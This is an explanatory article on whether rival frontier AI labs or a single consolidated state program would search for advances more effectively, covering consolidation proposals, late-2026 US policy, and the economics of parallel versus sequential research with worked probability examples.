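# Parallel research by rival AI labs versus one consolidated program

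## What is being compared: rival labs and a single state program

A few companies, known in the industry as frontier labs, train the world's most capable AI models. They work in parallel with similar inputs, each at its own expense. In late 2026 the main American ones are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini and is headquartered in London; Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok; and Meta. Microsoft also trains models and rents out computing capacity. China has its own frontier developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, but the proposals below concern the American companies and, in some versions, partners in allied countries.

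Some people in technology and government want to replace this rivalry with a consolidated program, a single organization directed or commissioned by a state. It would bring together the compute (specialized chips and the time they run), staff, technical secrets and decisions about what to try next that are now divided among the labs. Such a program might avoid much repeated work, but it might also try fewer ideas.

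### How a lab makes a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Before a lab commits to a big model, its researchers train many small ones, changing one thing at a time (such as the layout of the network, the filter that removes bad web pages, or the rule that updates the weights) and keeping what helps. A change that works at small scale can fail at large scale, so promising changes go through larger, more expensive tests. Changes that pass these tests go into the recipe, which is the full set of choices for one model, including its architecture, data, optimizer and training stages.

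Pre-training comes first and has traditionally used the most compute. The model predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Post-training then shapes skills and behavior. People write sample answers or rank the model's own, and reinforcement learning rewards attempts that pass a check, such as whether a sum is correct or a program runs. The final training run is the large run that produces the model the lab releases.

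Five rival labs that release models of about equal ability have paid for five final training runs, where a merged program might have paid for one. They have also paid for five sets of experiments, and since labs now keep most of their recipes secret, they must have investigated some questions that a competitor had already settled.

### The proposals for a single program

The best-known version of the idea comes from *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge into it (the ironic quotation marks are his). He thought this could happen without nationalization, through something like the Pentagon's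 dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture among the big cloud companies, the labs and the government, with trillions of dollars from Congress.

The program would pool everything that makes up a lab. Aschenbrenner wanted it to use every available GPU (the chip on which labs train models) and expected it to build a trillion-dollar cluster. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The program would guard recipes and weights against a determined foreign intelligence service, which he thinks private companies probably cannot do. A government chain of command would make decisions that chief executives make now. His example is whether to delay a training run for three months because the safety measurements look ambiguous, when intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

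Hardly any of the argument for a single program in *Situational Awareness* is about research. The reasons it gives are espionage, command over something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction, safety under commercial pressure, and the need for a lead over authoritarian states. Aschenbrenner thought security alone was nearly enough to decide the question. He says little about whether a merged lab would discover more, or discover it sooner, beyond remarking that a united effort would have more resources and talent. He also concedes that he is not confident a government project would be competent, and that scarcely anyone has worked out how to organize one. In a footnote, he expected the cost of computing clusters to leave only two or three leading players in any case. If that forecast is right, the alternative to one program is a very small group of labs, and merging them would lose less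 variety than the number of companies today suggests.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China, recommended that lawmakers "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The commission defined AGI as AI that equals or exceeds people across all cognitive domains. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, and all twelve commissioners voted for the report. The Manhattan Project was the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, but the two specific measures in the recommendation are much milder. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary would give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to fill those orders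 first.

The recommendation does not ask labs to merge. When Axios (2025) asked what the project would involve, commissioner Michael Kuiken said it had to be "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. Such a program pools public money and priority in the supply chain, but it could leave staff, secrets and research decisions where they are, with several labs competing for several contracts. *Manhattan Project* has therefore been a loose label from the start, and supporting the commission's version does not mean endorsing Aschenbrenner's.

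*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) later examined the practical side of how a national project could succeed or fail. It drew on twelve months of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists, from special forces operators to executives at the top labs, and warned that setting up and securing such a project would not be easy.

The newest version of a full merger surfaced in October 2026, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees about several ways the race might end, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. He called one of them the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), the main labs would merge into one organization modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that dozens of countries support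 together. Labs that no longer compete would have no reason to rush out ever stronger systems without enough safety controls. The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* also describes a looser arrangement, in which the labs might only channel their research through an international consortium that supplies models to the participating nations. That would pool knowledge and perhaps decisions, but not necessarily every chip and employee. Either way, many governments would share control, unlike in the American project that Aschenbrenner foresaw.

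Altman described the merger but did not recommend it. He reportedly favored an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would audit the strongest systems before release and monitor global compute use while the labs stayed separate. He also sketched an "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one developer pulls so far ahead that it can cut its rivals off from chips. This would produce a single program without a merger or state involvement, an outcome Altman called terrible. The News reported that he told staff OpenAI could not lose ground to competitors in the meantime, and Infobae reported that the company meant to choose which path to back within a year. All of this is secondhand, from people familiar with an internal meeting, and the nickname is Altman's, so it is weak evidence of what Hassabis would now propose.

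Proposals for government ownership of AI labs are often confused with proposals to merge them. In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A month later Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was floating the idea of giving American sovereign funds a five percent stake in each leading company. The journalist Ackerman (2026) went much further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objecting to leaving such a dangerous technology in the hands of oligarchs. None of these steps would by itself combine any research, because a government could own five labs outright and still let them compete.

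### Where US policy stands in December 2026

No publicly known merger of frontier labs into a state program had begun by the start of December 2026. Federal policy still treats the labs as separate companies that should police themselves and report accidents. Its starting point is the voluntary White House accord of September 29, in which the leading companies agreed to safety principles. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

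Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that on October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI.) The Force writes recommendations and has no labs or chips of its own. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its vice chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, and its subjects are cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the possible harm from excessive regulation. It is also considering whether the law should require labs to report breaches and hacking incidents to the government. The Force has 120 days to report, which is early February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Clayton said on October 17 that the public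 wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", but added that officials were not holding developers back.

Aschenbrenner had written that the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs would probably be a major factor in triggering the government project. That autumn, the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. In an interview after the Force's first meeting, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, Clayton cited the case as a sign of how far people will go to overtake the United States. The government did not move to consolidate the labs. Instead, the Force used that meeting to set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and to commission a risk study from the president's science council. The case is a weak test of Aschenbrenner's guess, though,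 since Clayton did not say that any state was behind the device.

In November the Justice Department created a task force of its own to keep foreign actors and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI. In the announcement, Attorney General Todd Blanche said that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators". Novak's *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This* quotes the line with some scorn. A press-release statement is weak evidence, but this one points away from a state takeover. The same week, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, and the new members take their seats in January 2027. Hindustan Times reports Democratic complaints that the Force lacks enforceable safeguards and congressional backing, but no demand for a merger.

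The labs are now asking for binding rules. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory audits, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training runs or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Hassabis backed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, says the eleven weeks since Amodei's first appeal in September brought "no new laws, no real enforcement". As Axios describes them, all of these proposals would leave the labs separate.

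OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are cooperating more closely by setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a self-regulatory body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. They plan to launch it around the turn of the year. According to Infobae, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia oppose it because they say it would shield the three biggest labs from smaller competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science council, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's plan, arguing that startups cannot absorb the fixed costs of compliance as large labs can. If these critics are right, regulation could reduce the number of rival labs even without mergers.

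None of this refutes Aschenbrenner's forecast, because he expected the project to start between late 2026 and 2028. He also pointed out that Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project, so public silence is only limited evidence that no such project exists. But a merger that moved the best-known researchers in the field to a secure site would be hard to hide from their colleagues.

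### Wasted effort and wider search

One argument for consolidation is that rival labs waste effort repeating each other's work. Suppose a lab finds that a way of filtering web text improves its models, and keeps it secret. Four competitors then use chips and months of work to find the same thing. This is duplication, the repetition of work whose result somebody already knows and could have shared. A single program would run the experiment once and share the result with all its researchers. It might still have the experiment repeated independently to catch mistakes. This kind of repetition, called replication, is worthwhile. The amount of waste therefore depends on how much of the labs' overlapping work is duplication and how much is replication.

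Defenders of rivalry claim that several labs explore more approaches than a single program would. An approach here is a technical route to the goal that can fail for reasons that don't affect the other routes. When one lab's research chief dismisses an approach, a competitor may still try it, whereas an approach that the leaders of a single program reject may go untried. A single program could fund several approaches, as the Manhattan Project did, but its leaders would have to keep choosing to. The argument for rivalry also depends on the labs trying different approaches. If they all follow nearly the same recipe, they will fail together where it fails, and funding the additional labs buys very little exploration.

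## Counting labs, approaches and decision-makers separately

The number of rival labs is a poor measure of how widely they search, because several labs can follow the same approach and a single program can pursue several. The debate over consolidation tends to conflate four quantities that can change separately: how many organizations work on the problem, how many approaches they follow, how many people can decide on their own to fund an approach, and how much the teams tell one another.

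A merger reduces the number of organizations, but that alone doesn't determine what happens to the research. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) presents an economic model in which a merger reduces both the duplication of research and the variety of projects that firms develop. Someone who counts only one of these could see either an improvement or a loss, depending on which they count. The model contains no estimate for AI labs.

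The number of decision-makers can fall without researchers moving. Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman (2022) studied a reorganization that centralized authority over development while few if any inventors changed location. Afterwards, the development units duplicated each other's inventions less, and any given invention was less likely to reach the market. Fewer inventions may have reached the market because central managers stopped good ideas or because they dropped bad ones sooner. The study covers development, the later work of turning an invention into a product, so its findings may not apply to the search for new approaches.

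Military procurement has often had one decision-maker and several organizations doing the work. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recounts that American authorities supported several competing designs, and then two full-scale prototypes, while developing the F-22 and F-35 fighters. Several companies could propose an aircraft, but one customer chose which designs went forward. The contracts that the US-China commission recommended for AI would create the same arrangement if labs came to depend on the money. As long as labs have large revenues of their own, each can still pay for an approach that officials dislike.

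Separate teams learn about one another's work to varying degrees, because secrets leak. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, list public science, staff who change employers, and patents among the channels. They add that simply knowing someone has solved a problem is very valuable. As an example, they cite a history of the transistor, which estimated that by the end of 1947 perhaps 25 organizations could have made one just from learning that it was possible. A lab that releases a model with a new ability gives its rivals the same kind of hint, even if it doesn't publish how it made the model.

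### Duplication, replication and diversity

The four cases in the table differ in at least one of these quantities. The last column gives the term for what the additional team or design contributes.

| Case | Organizations | Approaches | Independent decision-makers | Shared results | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs use one recipe in secret | 2 | 1 | 2 | No | Duplication |
| Two labs use one recipe to check each other | 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Replication |
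| Two labs use different recipes | 2 | 2, if the recipes can fail separately | 2 | Usually little | Diversity |
| One program runs several designs | 1 | Several | 1 | Yes, if managers arrange it | Diversity |

Two labs that run the same experiments on the same recipe are replicating each other's work if they compare results, but only duplicating it if they keep the results secret. Comparing results is useful because a gain in a small training run may be luck. Dasgupta and Maskin make the same distinction. They hold that society gains nothing when researchers make the same discovery a second, third or fourth time, but say in a footnote that independent confirmation is "a different matter altogether".

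Two labs with different recipes add diversity only if the recipes differ in a way that could make one fail while the other succeeds. No two labs make identical choices, so counting recipes will nearly always overstate the industry's diversity. For example, according to Scherer, DuPont synthesized 81 different polyamide compounds in 1934 in its search for what became nylon, and took five of them into further experiments. These were 81 candidates for the best polyamide fiber but only one bet on polyamides, since all 81 would have failed if polyamides had been unsuitable.

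A single program that runs several designs also has diversity. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, gave the standard definition of a parallel strategy as "the simultaneous pursuit of two or more distinct approaches to a ...", where success with any one of them would be enough (quoted in Lenfle (2011), *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). They contrasted it with a sequential strategy, in which the manager commits to the approach that looks best and turns to another only if it fails. The definition doesn't require rival organizations. They wrote it for a project manager who had the authority to start and stop every team.

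In the 1950s, economists at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, complained that the service ran its research too centrally and argued that avoiding duplication was not necessarily a virtue. One of them, Nelson, made this case in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). As Lenfle reports, he stressed that parallel work does not imply duplication, because the teams pursue different designs. In a 1961 article that Scherer quotes, Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". His defense against the charge of waste applies to rival AI labs only to the extent that their designs differ, and it applies equally well to a consolidated program with several designs.

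### The arithmetic of correlated bets

A calculation with invented numbers can show how much the difference between teams and approaches matters. In this example, an approach has a 50% chance of being viable, meaning that it can reach the goal at all. A team on a viable approach succeeds 60% of the time, because even a sound idea can fail through bugs or poor decisions. A team on an approach that isn't viable always fails. One team on one approach therefore succeeds 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time.

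If four teams work on the same approach and it is viable, all four fail 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 2.6% of the time, so at least one succeeds 97.4% of the time. But the approach is viable only half the time, so the overall chance of success is 49%. The general formula is *q*(1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*), where *q* is the chance that an approach is viable, *s* is a team's chance of success on a viable approach and *n* is the number of teams. Adding teams cannot raise the result above *q*, which is 50% here.

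If four teams try four independent approaches, each with a 70% chance of failing, all four fail 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24% of the time, so at least one succeeds 76% of the time. The formula is 1 − (1 − *qs*)^*n*. (Scherer writes it as 1 − *q*^*N*, but his *q* is the chance that an approach fails, 0.7 here.) Chips and salaries cost the same as before, and the chance of success is 27 percentage points higher.

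Extra teams on one approach are useful because they protect against bad execution. Three extra teams raised the chance of success from 30% to 49%. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* accepts some duplication for this reason, but warns that competing firms may produce too much of it. The gain shrinks quickly with each added team, from 12 points for the second to about 5 for the third and about 2 for the fourth.

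An average of 1.2 of the four teams succeed in both arrangements, but the successes are more concentrated when the teams share one approach. If any team succeeds, about 2.5 do on average with a shared approach, compared with 1.6 with independent approaches. Dasgupta and Maskin use the sociologist Robert Merton's term "multiples" for the same discovery made by several teams. They expect multiples even among a small number of teams if similar researchers pursue similar projects. They also point out that historians seldom record failures, so a count of multiples understates the repeated effort. In this example, the shared approach is a dead end half the time, and then all four teams spend their money on it and produce no multiple to count.

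Aschenbrenner expects a united effort to have more resources and talent, which in these terms means a higher *s*. Raising *s* helps little when teams share an approach. If *s* rises from 0.6 to 0.9, four teams on one approach improve from 49% to 50%, while four teams on independent approaches improve from 76% to 91%. Even with *s* equal to 1, one team would succeed only 50% of the time, slightly less often than two teams on independent approaches with *s* at 0.6 (51%).

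This is an argument against putting everything behind one approach, whether one organization does the work or several do. The formulas don't include the number of organizations, so a single program that ran all four approaches would also reach 76%. They don't include the number of independent decision-makers either, but that number matters earlier, when someone has to choose the four approaches and keep funding the ones that look bad.

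The example may make diversity look too good because it assumes that all four approaches are equally promising. Research chiefs have reasons for backing a favorite. But the alternatives can be much less promising and still be worth trying. Suppose the favorite has a 50% chance of being viable and each of three alternatives has a one in six chance. One team on each approach then gives a 49% chance of success, the same as four teams on the favorite. If the alternatives are any less promising than that, it is better to put all four teams on the favorite. These figures leave out the cost of starting a new approach, which affects how many are worth pursuing.

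Communication matters most after a failure. A team that fails cannot tell whether the approach or its own work was at fault. In the example, one failure lowers the chance that the approach is viable from 50% to 29%, so another attempt would still seem to have a 17% chance of success. If four labs fail in secret, each is left with that estimate and may well try again. If they shared their results, they would put the chance of viability at 2.5% and the chance that another attempt would succeed at 1.5%.

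The formulas treat the teams as isolated, so they leave out another benefit of communication. Lenfle concludes from the Manhattan Project that managers can combine approaches or add new ones along the way, as well as pick a winner. Scherer reports that learning across simultaneous projects strengthens the case for running them in parallel. The case for running projects one at a time gets stronger when finished projects make later ones more likely to succeed. Rival labs that keep secrets lose some of the gains from sharing what they learn, even when their approaches differ. A single program could capture more of those gains, though teams that talk constantly may develop shared blind spots.

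### When the approaches share a hidden flaw

The 76% figure depends on the four approaches failing for unrelated reasons. Every team would fail if all four approaches rested on the same unexamined assumption, for instance that more training compute will keep producing more capable models, and that assumption were false.

Suppose the assumption holds with probability *h* = 0.8. Each approach is still viable 50% of the time overall, and each team on its own still succeeds 30% of the time, which isolates the effect of the shared flaw. Each approach must then be viable 62.5% of the time when the assumption holds, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A team's chance of success in that case is 0.625 × 0.6 = 37.5%. All four teams then fail 15% of the time, so at least one succeeds 85% of the time. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of 68%. The general formula is *h*(1 − (1 − *qs*/*h*)^*n*).

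| Teams | All on one approach | Each on its own independent approach | Each on its own approach, with a 20% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 42% | 51% | 49% |
| 4 | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| 8 | 50% | 94% | 78% |

The flaw lowers the chance of success only slightly for two teams but a great deal for eight, because no number of teams can raise it above 80%. The chance falls further as the flaw becomes more likely. If the assumption has a 40% chance of being false, at least one of four teams succeeds 56% of the time. At 50%, the four approaches all work or all fail together, and the figure is 49%, the same as if all four teams had used one approach. Four labs with four recipes can therefore amount to anything from one approach to four, and their leaders may not know which, because the flaw is hidden.

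Venture capital funds, which invest in many risky startups, face the same problem. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) modeled a fund with 40 investments, each with a 2% chance of becoming a "unicorn", a startup worth at least a billion dollars. The fund had no unicorn 44.5% of the time if the investments were independent, and 54.6% of the time if they were correlated. Doubling each investment's chance to 4% cut the risk of having none to 19.6% in the independent case but only to 33.4% in the correlated one. These figures come from a model of startups, so their sizes don't transfer to AI research, but the pattern matches the arithmetic above, in which improving the teams helped less when they tended to fail together.

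Correlation can also help a searcher. Dasgupta and Maskin note that basic research sometimes has only one right way to proceed, and nobody knows in advance which it is. If one approach fails, the others are then more likely to be right. If exactly one of two approaches is viable, putting a team on each gives a 60% chance of success, compared with 51% if the approaches were independent and 42% if both teams took the same one.

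## When pursuing several approaches at once is worth the cost

More independent approaches raise the chance of success, but each one costs money, and the later ones add less than the first few. Nelson, the RAND economist, asked how many are worth paying for. He advised the Air Force to start several designs for the same weapon, spend a little on each, and drop the weaker ones as test results replaced guesses.

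Nelson thought pursuing several designs at once made most sense when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody could tell which design was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the whole system. If time was short, he thought the developer should run more projects and spend faster on each. He even accepted that it could be good strategy to finish several systems and compare them before awarding the production contract.

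### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Nelson's example is a new fighter aircraft, which Scherer works through again in his 2011 paper. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and fly. Flying it shows whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. The Air Force finishes only one design, choosing a poor one only if every prototype turns out poor.

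With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million, and the expected time is 58 months. A second prototype adds $10 million but cuts the chance of ending up with a poor design from 60% to 36%. A poor design costs $50 million more to finish, so the second prototype saves $12 million on average. Building two prototypes is therefore both cheaper and faster than building one. A third also costs $10 million but saves only $7.2 million, so from the third on, the Air Force pays more for each added prototype than it saves, in exchange for a shorter expected time. The other figures in the table are calculated from the same inputs.

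| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Price of each month the last prototype saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | – |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | Less than nothing |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $0.65 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $2.2 million |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $4.8 million |

Nelson assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million to finish a month sooner, which makes three prototypes the best choice. A fourth prototype is worth its cost only if finishing a month sooner is worth at least $2.2 million.

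His conditions matter because parallel work isn't worthwhile when the early stage is expensive or the first guess is usually right. At $1 million a month, the second prototype is worth $19.2 million in money and time, so if it costs more than that, the Air Force should build only one. If 90% of designs were good instead of 40%, the second prototype would be worth $7.2 million, less than it costs.

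Scherer's main objection is that Nelson compared parallel prototypes only with a single prototype, not with trying designs one after another. The Air Force could build one, drop it if it is poor, and build another, up to three in all. That costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. Building three prototypes at once is better than building up to three in a row if a month of delay costs more than about $540,000.

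### The best of several attempts

Nelson's designs come in two grades. If quality instead varies by degrees, the benefit of extra attempts comes from picking the best. If quality follows a bell curve and the attempts are independent, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations (a common measure of spread) above the mean. The average is 0.85 for the best of three, 1.03 for the best of four and 1.16 for the best of five, so the fifth attempt adds less than a quarter of what the second did. If one standard deviation of quality is worth 100 and each attempt costs 20, the third is worth funding but the fourth isn't. If each attempt costs 15, the fourth is worth funding too.

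### A worked example with six paths

In other projects a solution either works or doesn't, and one working solution is enough. Suppose success is worth 100, and each path costs 5 and has an independent 0.3 probability of success. The first path adds 30 to the expected value. The second matters only if the first fails, which happens 70% of the time, so it adds 0.7 × 30 = 21. In general, path number *n* adds *V* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), where *V* is the value of success and *p* is the chance that one path succeeds. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) gives this formula in different notation. It follows that adding paths is worthwhile until the next one would add less than it costs.

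| Paths | Gain from the last path | Expected value minus total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 25 |
| 2 | 21 | 41 |
| 3 | 14.7 | 50.7 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 56.0 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 58.19 |
| 6 | 5.04 | 58.24 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 56.8 |

Six paths give the highest net value, 58. Five are nearly as good, and three yield 87% of the maximum. Being slightly off in the number of paths therefore makes little difference in this case, as long as there is more than one.

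A larger prize justifies more approaches, but the best number grows more slowly than the prize. If success were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the best number would rise from 6 to 12. The enormous stakes that people attach to AGI therefore justify more approaches than an ordinary product would, but not an unlimited number.

On average, 4.2 of the six paths fail, and the 1.8 that succeed include about 0.9 that aren't needed, because one success is enough. Most of the money therefore goes to failures and spare successes, even though no plan that starts all its paths at once does better. So the fact that most of the industry's research produces nothing useful doesn't prove waste. The industry would be wasting money if it ran many more paths than the best number, which competing firms have their own reasons to do, or if the paths weren't really different.

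Trying one path at a time costs less. It takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.3 attempts, which cost about 17, so the net value is 83 if delay does no harm, which is rarely the case. Suppose each extra round shrinks everything still to come, including later costs, by a fraction *d*. The net value is then 25 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × (1 − *d*)), which falls below 58 once *d* passes about 18%. If delay shrinks only the prize and the later paths still cost 5 each, the threshold is about 14%. For a lab that expects a rival to take most of the market in a few months, *d* is well above both thresholds. For a university group with a problem nobody else is working on, it is probably well below them.

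A middle course is to start three paths and launch three more only if all of those fail. With an 18% loss per round, this nets about 65, compared with 58 or 59 for either extreme. Starting all six at once would be better only if the delay destroyed more than 57% of the value. A single program or a single lab can schedule work this way, but rival labs together can't, because nobody can hold three of them in reserve.

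### Mixing rounds, and rare large payoffs

Scherer's 2011 paper extends this comparison to cases where success is much less likely. In one calculation, which he compares with screening molecules for a new drug, each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year for over two decades. He worked out the most profitable number of trials for one round, and for two, three and four rounds, with each round going ahead only if the earlier ones failed.

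| Rounds | Trials per round | Most trials in total | Chance of eventual success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 66% | 1.00 year |
| 2 | 87 | 174 | 83% | 1.42 years |
| 3 | 74 | 222 | 89% | 1.70 years |
| 4 | 66 | 264 | 93% | 1.92 years |

Scherer found that splitting the work into two rounds was much more profitable than doing it all at once, but that a third and a fourth round added little. The result accounts for the income lost by finishing later. It leaves out learning between rounds, which would further favor sequential work, and the possibility that a competitor finishes first.

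The exact schedule matters less than the rough number of trials under way at once. In the 1966 paper, Scherer found the cheapest way to spread 60 trials, each with a 5% chance of success, over six periods. That schedule starts with 6 trials and builds up to 17 in the last period, because an early success would make the big final rounds unnecessary. It costs only 3.3% less than running ten trials per period.

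A second success often adds value, unlike in these examples, because successful projects differ greatly in how much they are worth. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations accounted for between 48% and 93% of all profits in the samples he and others had studied. To see how this affects the best number of trials, he simulated throwing darts at random at boards of 100 cells, each holding a payoff. Hitting the same cell twice earned nothing extra. Most payoffs were small and a few were huge. The average cell was worth $7,032, while the richest cell on a board averaged $334,532, nearly half of the average board's total.

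At $4,000 a throw or less, the best result came from 100 throws, the most Scherer tried, although about 36 of every 100 hit a cell that another dart had already hit. Someone with perfect aim would have stopped at 29 throws at that price. At $8,000 or more, the best number was 20. These exact numbers are not very reliable. A random throw had an average payoff of $7,032, so it should lose money at $8,000, yet 20 throws came out $80,650 ahead on average. Scherer says the throws in the 20-dart trials were unusually lucky, and he ran only 40 boards, few enough for a handful of jackpots to swing the result. The general finding that lower prices justify more throws is more reliable. If a few ideas are worth far more than the rest and nobody can spot them in advance, it pays to make many cheap attempts, even though many will overlap.

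### When trial and error works better

The examples so far leave out what a later team can learn from an earlier one's failure. In the 1966 paper, Scherer argues that ideas pass more usefully from earlier projects to later ones than between projects running side by side. Suppose that in the six-path example the first failure raises the next attempt's chance of success from 30% to 40%, and a second failure raises it to 50%, where it stays. With an 18% loss per round, trying the paths one at a time then nets about 67 instead of 59.

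Learning matters most when nobody knows all the factors that will decide the outcome. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, by Sommer and Loch, compares two strategies for such projects. Selectionism means running several independent approaches and picking the best at the end, and trial and error means changing the plan as information arrives. Sommer and Loch simulated a project as a search on a rugged landscape, where each position is a design and its height is the payoff. A team moves to nearby positions that look higher and can get stuck on a minor peak. Several teams that start in different places are likely to reach different peaks, and the project can keep the highest.

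When teams can accurately judge how good each design is, the best number of parallel trials grows as the problem gets more complex, meaning that it has more variables that affect one another. Sommer and Loch find that unforeseeable factors can reverse this. The teams' measurements then leave out something important, and the more the variables interact, the less each extra trial reveals about which design is best, so the best number of trials may fall. If the project faces unforeseeable factors and the team cannot test in realistic conditions of use, trial and error works better than running several approaches in parallel and choosing the best (selectionism).

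This condition matters for the choice between rival labs and one program. A lab that releases its models learns from millions of users which ones work. A program that kept its models inside a secure site, as Aschenbrenner proposed, would need another way to find out, or it could run several approaches and still pick the wrong one. The simulation doesn't model AI research, so this is a concern rather than a finding about labs.

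*Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty* (De Meyer, Loch and Pich, 2006) describes how badly planning can fail to predict a project's problems. Cleveland Cliffs, an American mining company, and the German engineering firm Lurgi built the first plant to convert iron ore with a new hydrogen process. They listed the risks in detail before construction began in 1997, but few of the predicted problems occurred. After a smooth first phase in early 1999, the engineers met one unexpected problem after another, and each repair meant cooling the plant down and removing explosive gas. The owners replaced the project's leaders in 2000, and the plant worked in 2001. A second plant built alongside it from the same plans would probably have had the same problems at twice the cost.

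For less extreme cases, De Meyer and colleagues suggest comparing the cost of running parallel trials with the cost of learning and trying again. They would run parallel trials where these are cheap and learning is expensive, for example when a test market would reveal the product to competitors. Where a trial costs tens of millions of dollars but revisions are cheap, they would run a single effort and adjust it along the way. If both are expensive, the team has to try to get it right the first time, as Boeing did with the 777, whose first flying prototype it later sold as a commercial aircraft. In AI, small experiments seem to resemble the cheap trials and a final training run the Boeing prototype, so a lab or a program could sensibly run many small experiments but only one final training run. When complexity and unforeseeable factors come together, De Meyer and colleagues advise starting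 parallel trials only after the team has learned enough to understand the problem somewhat better.

They also point out that rewarding only the winner can discourage cooperation. In their invented example, seven parties search the jungle of Laos for a lost nuclear bomb, and whichever finds it earns a huge reward. If the parties care too much about the reward, they will stop helping one another and may hide what they know. Rival labs already have that incentive. A single program could reduce it by rewarding all its teams for the shared result, though it would also need a way to keep them working hard.

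### Whether early results come cheaply

Nelson's strategy depends on learning a lot before spending a lot. Burton Klein, his colleague at RAND, looked for evidence in about fifty case studies, mostly of military projects. In *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, Klein (1962) reports that testing a preliminary jet engine predicted its final performance much better than a paper study could. The test cost perhaps $5 million to $15 million, while full development might cost more than $150 million. By the time the developer had spent a third to a half of the budget, it was usually clear which engines would be good.

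Klein's statistics give more modest support. Across eight missile programs, errors in the predicted completion date shrank at a fairly constant rate instead of mostly at the start. Cost estimates for 22 aircraft and missile systems improved in about the same way. He argued that because early work is cheap, early learning must look faster when measured against spending than against time, but he didn't have the spending data to show it. His radar cases can support either side. In ten of twelve programs, the developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it. Reaching that test was cheap by comparison, but many problems remained.

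Scherer, then at Harvard, replied in a comment printed with Klein's paper. Based on his group's weapons data, he agreed that developers learn early whether a design is feasible and roughly how well it will perform, but said they usually learn late how reliable it is, what it costs to run and how useful it is to the military. If AI research is similar, small training runs would show early whether an idea works at all, but labs would learn much later whether the finished model is dependable enough to use. Small runs can also mislead, because gains at small scale can vanish in a large model.

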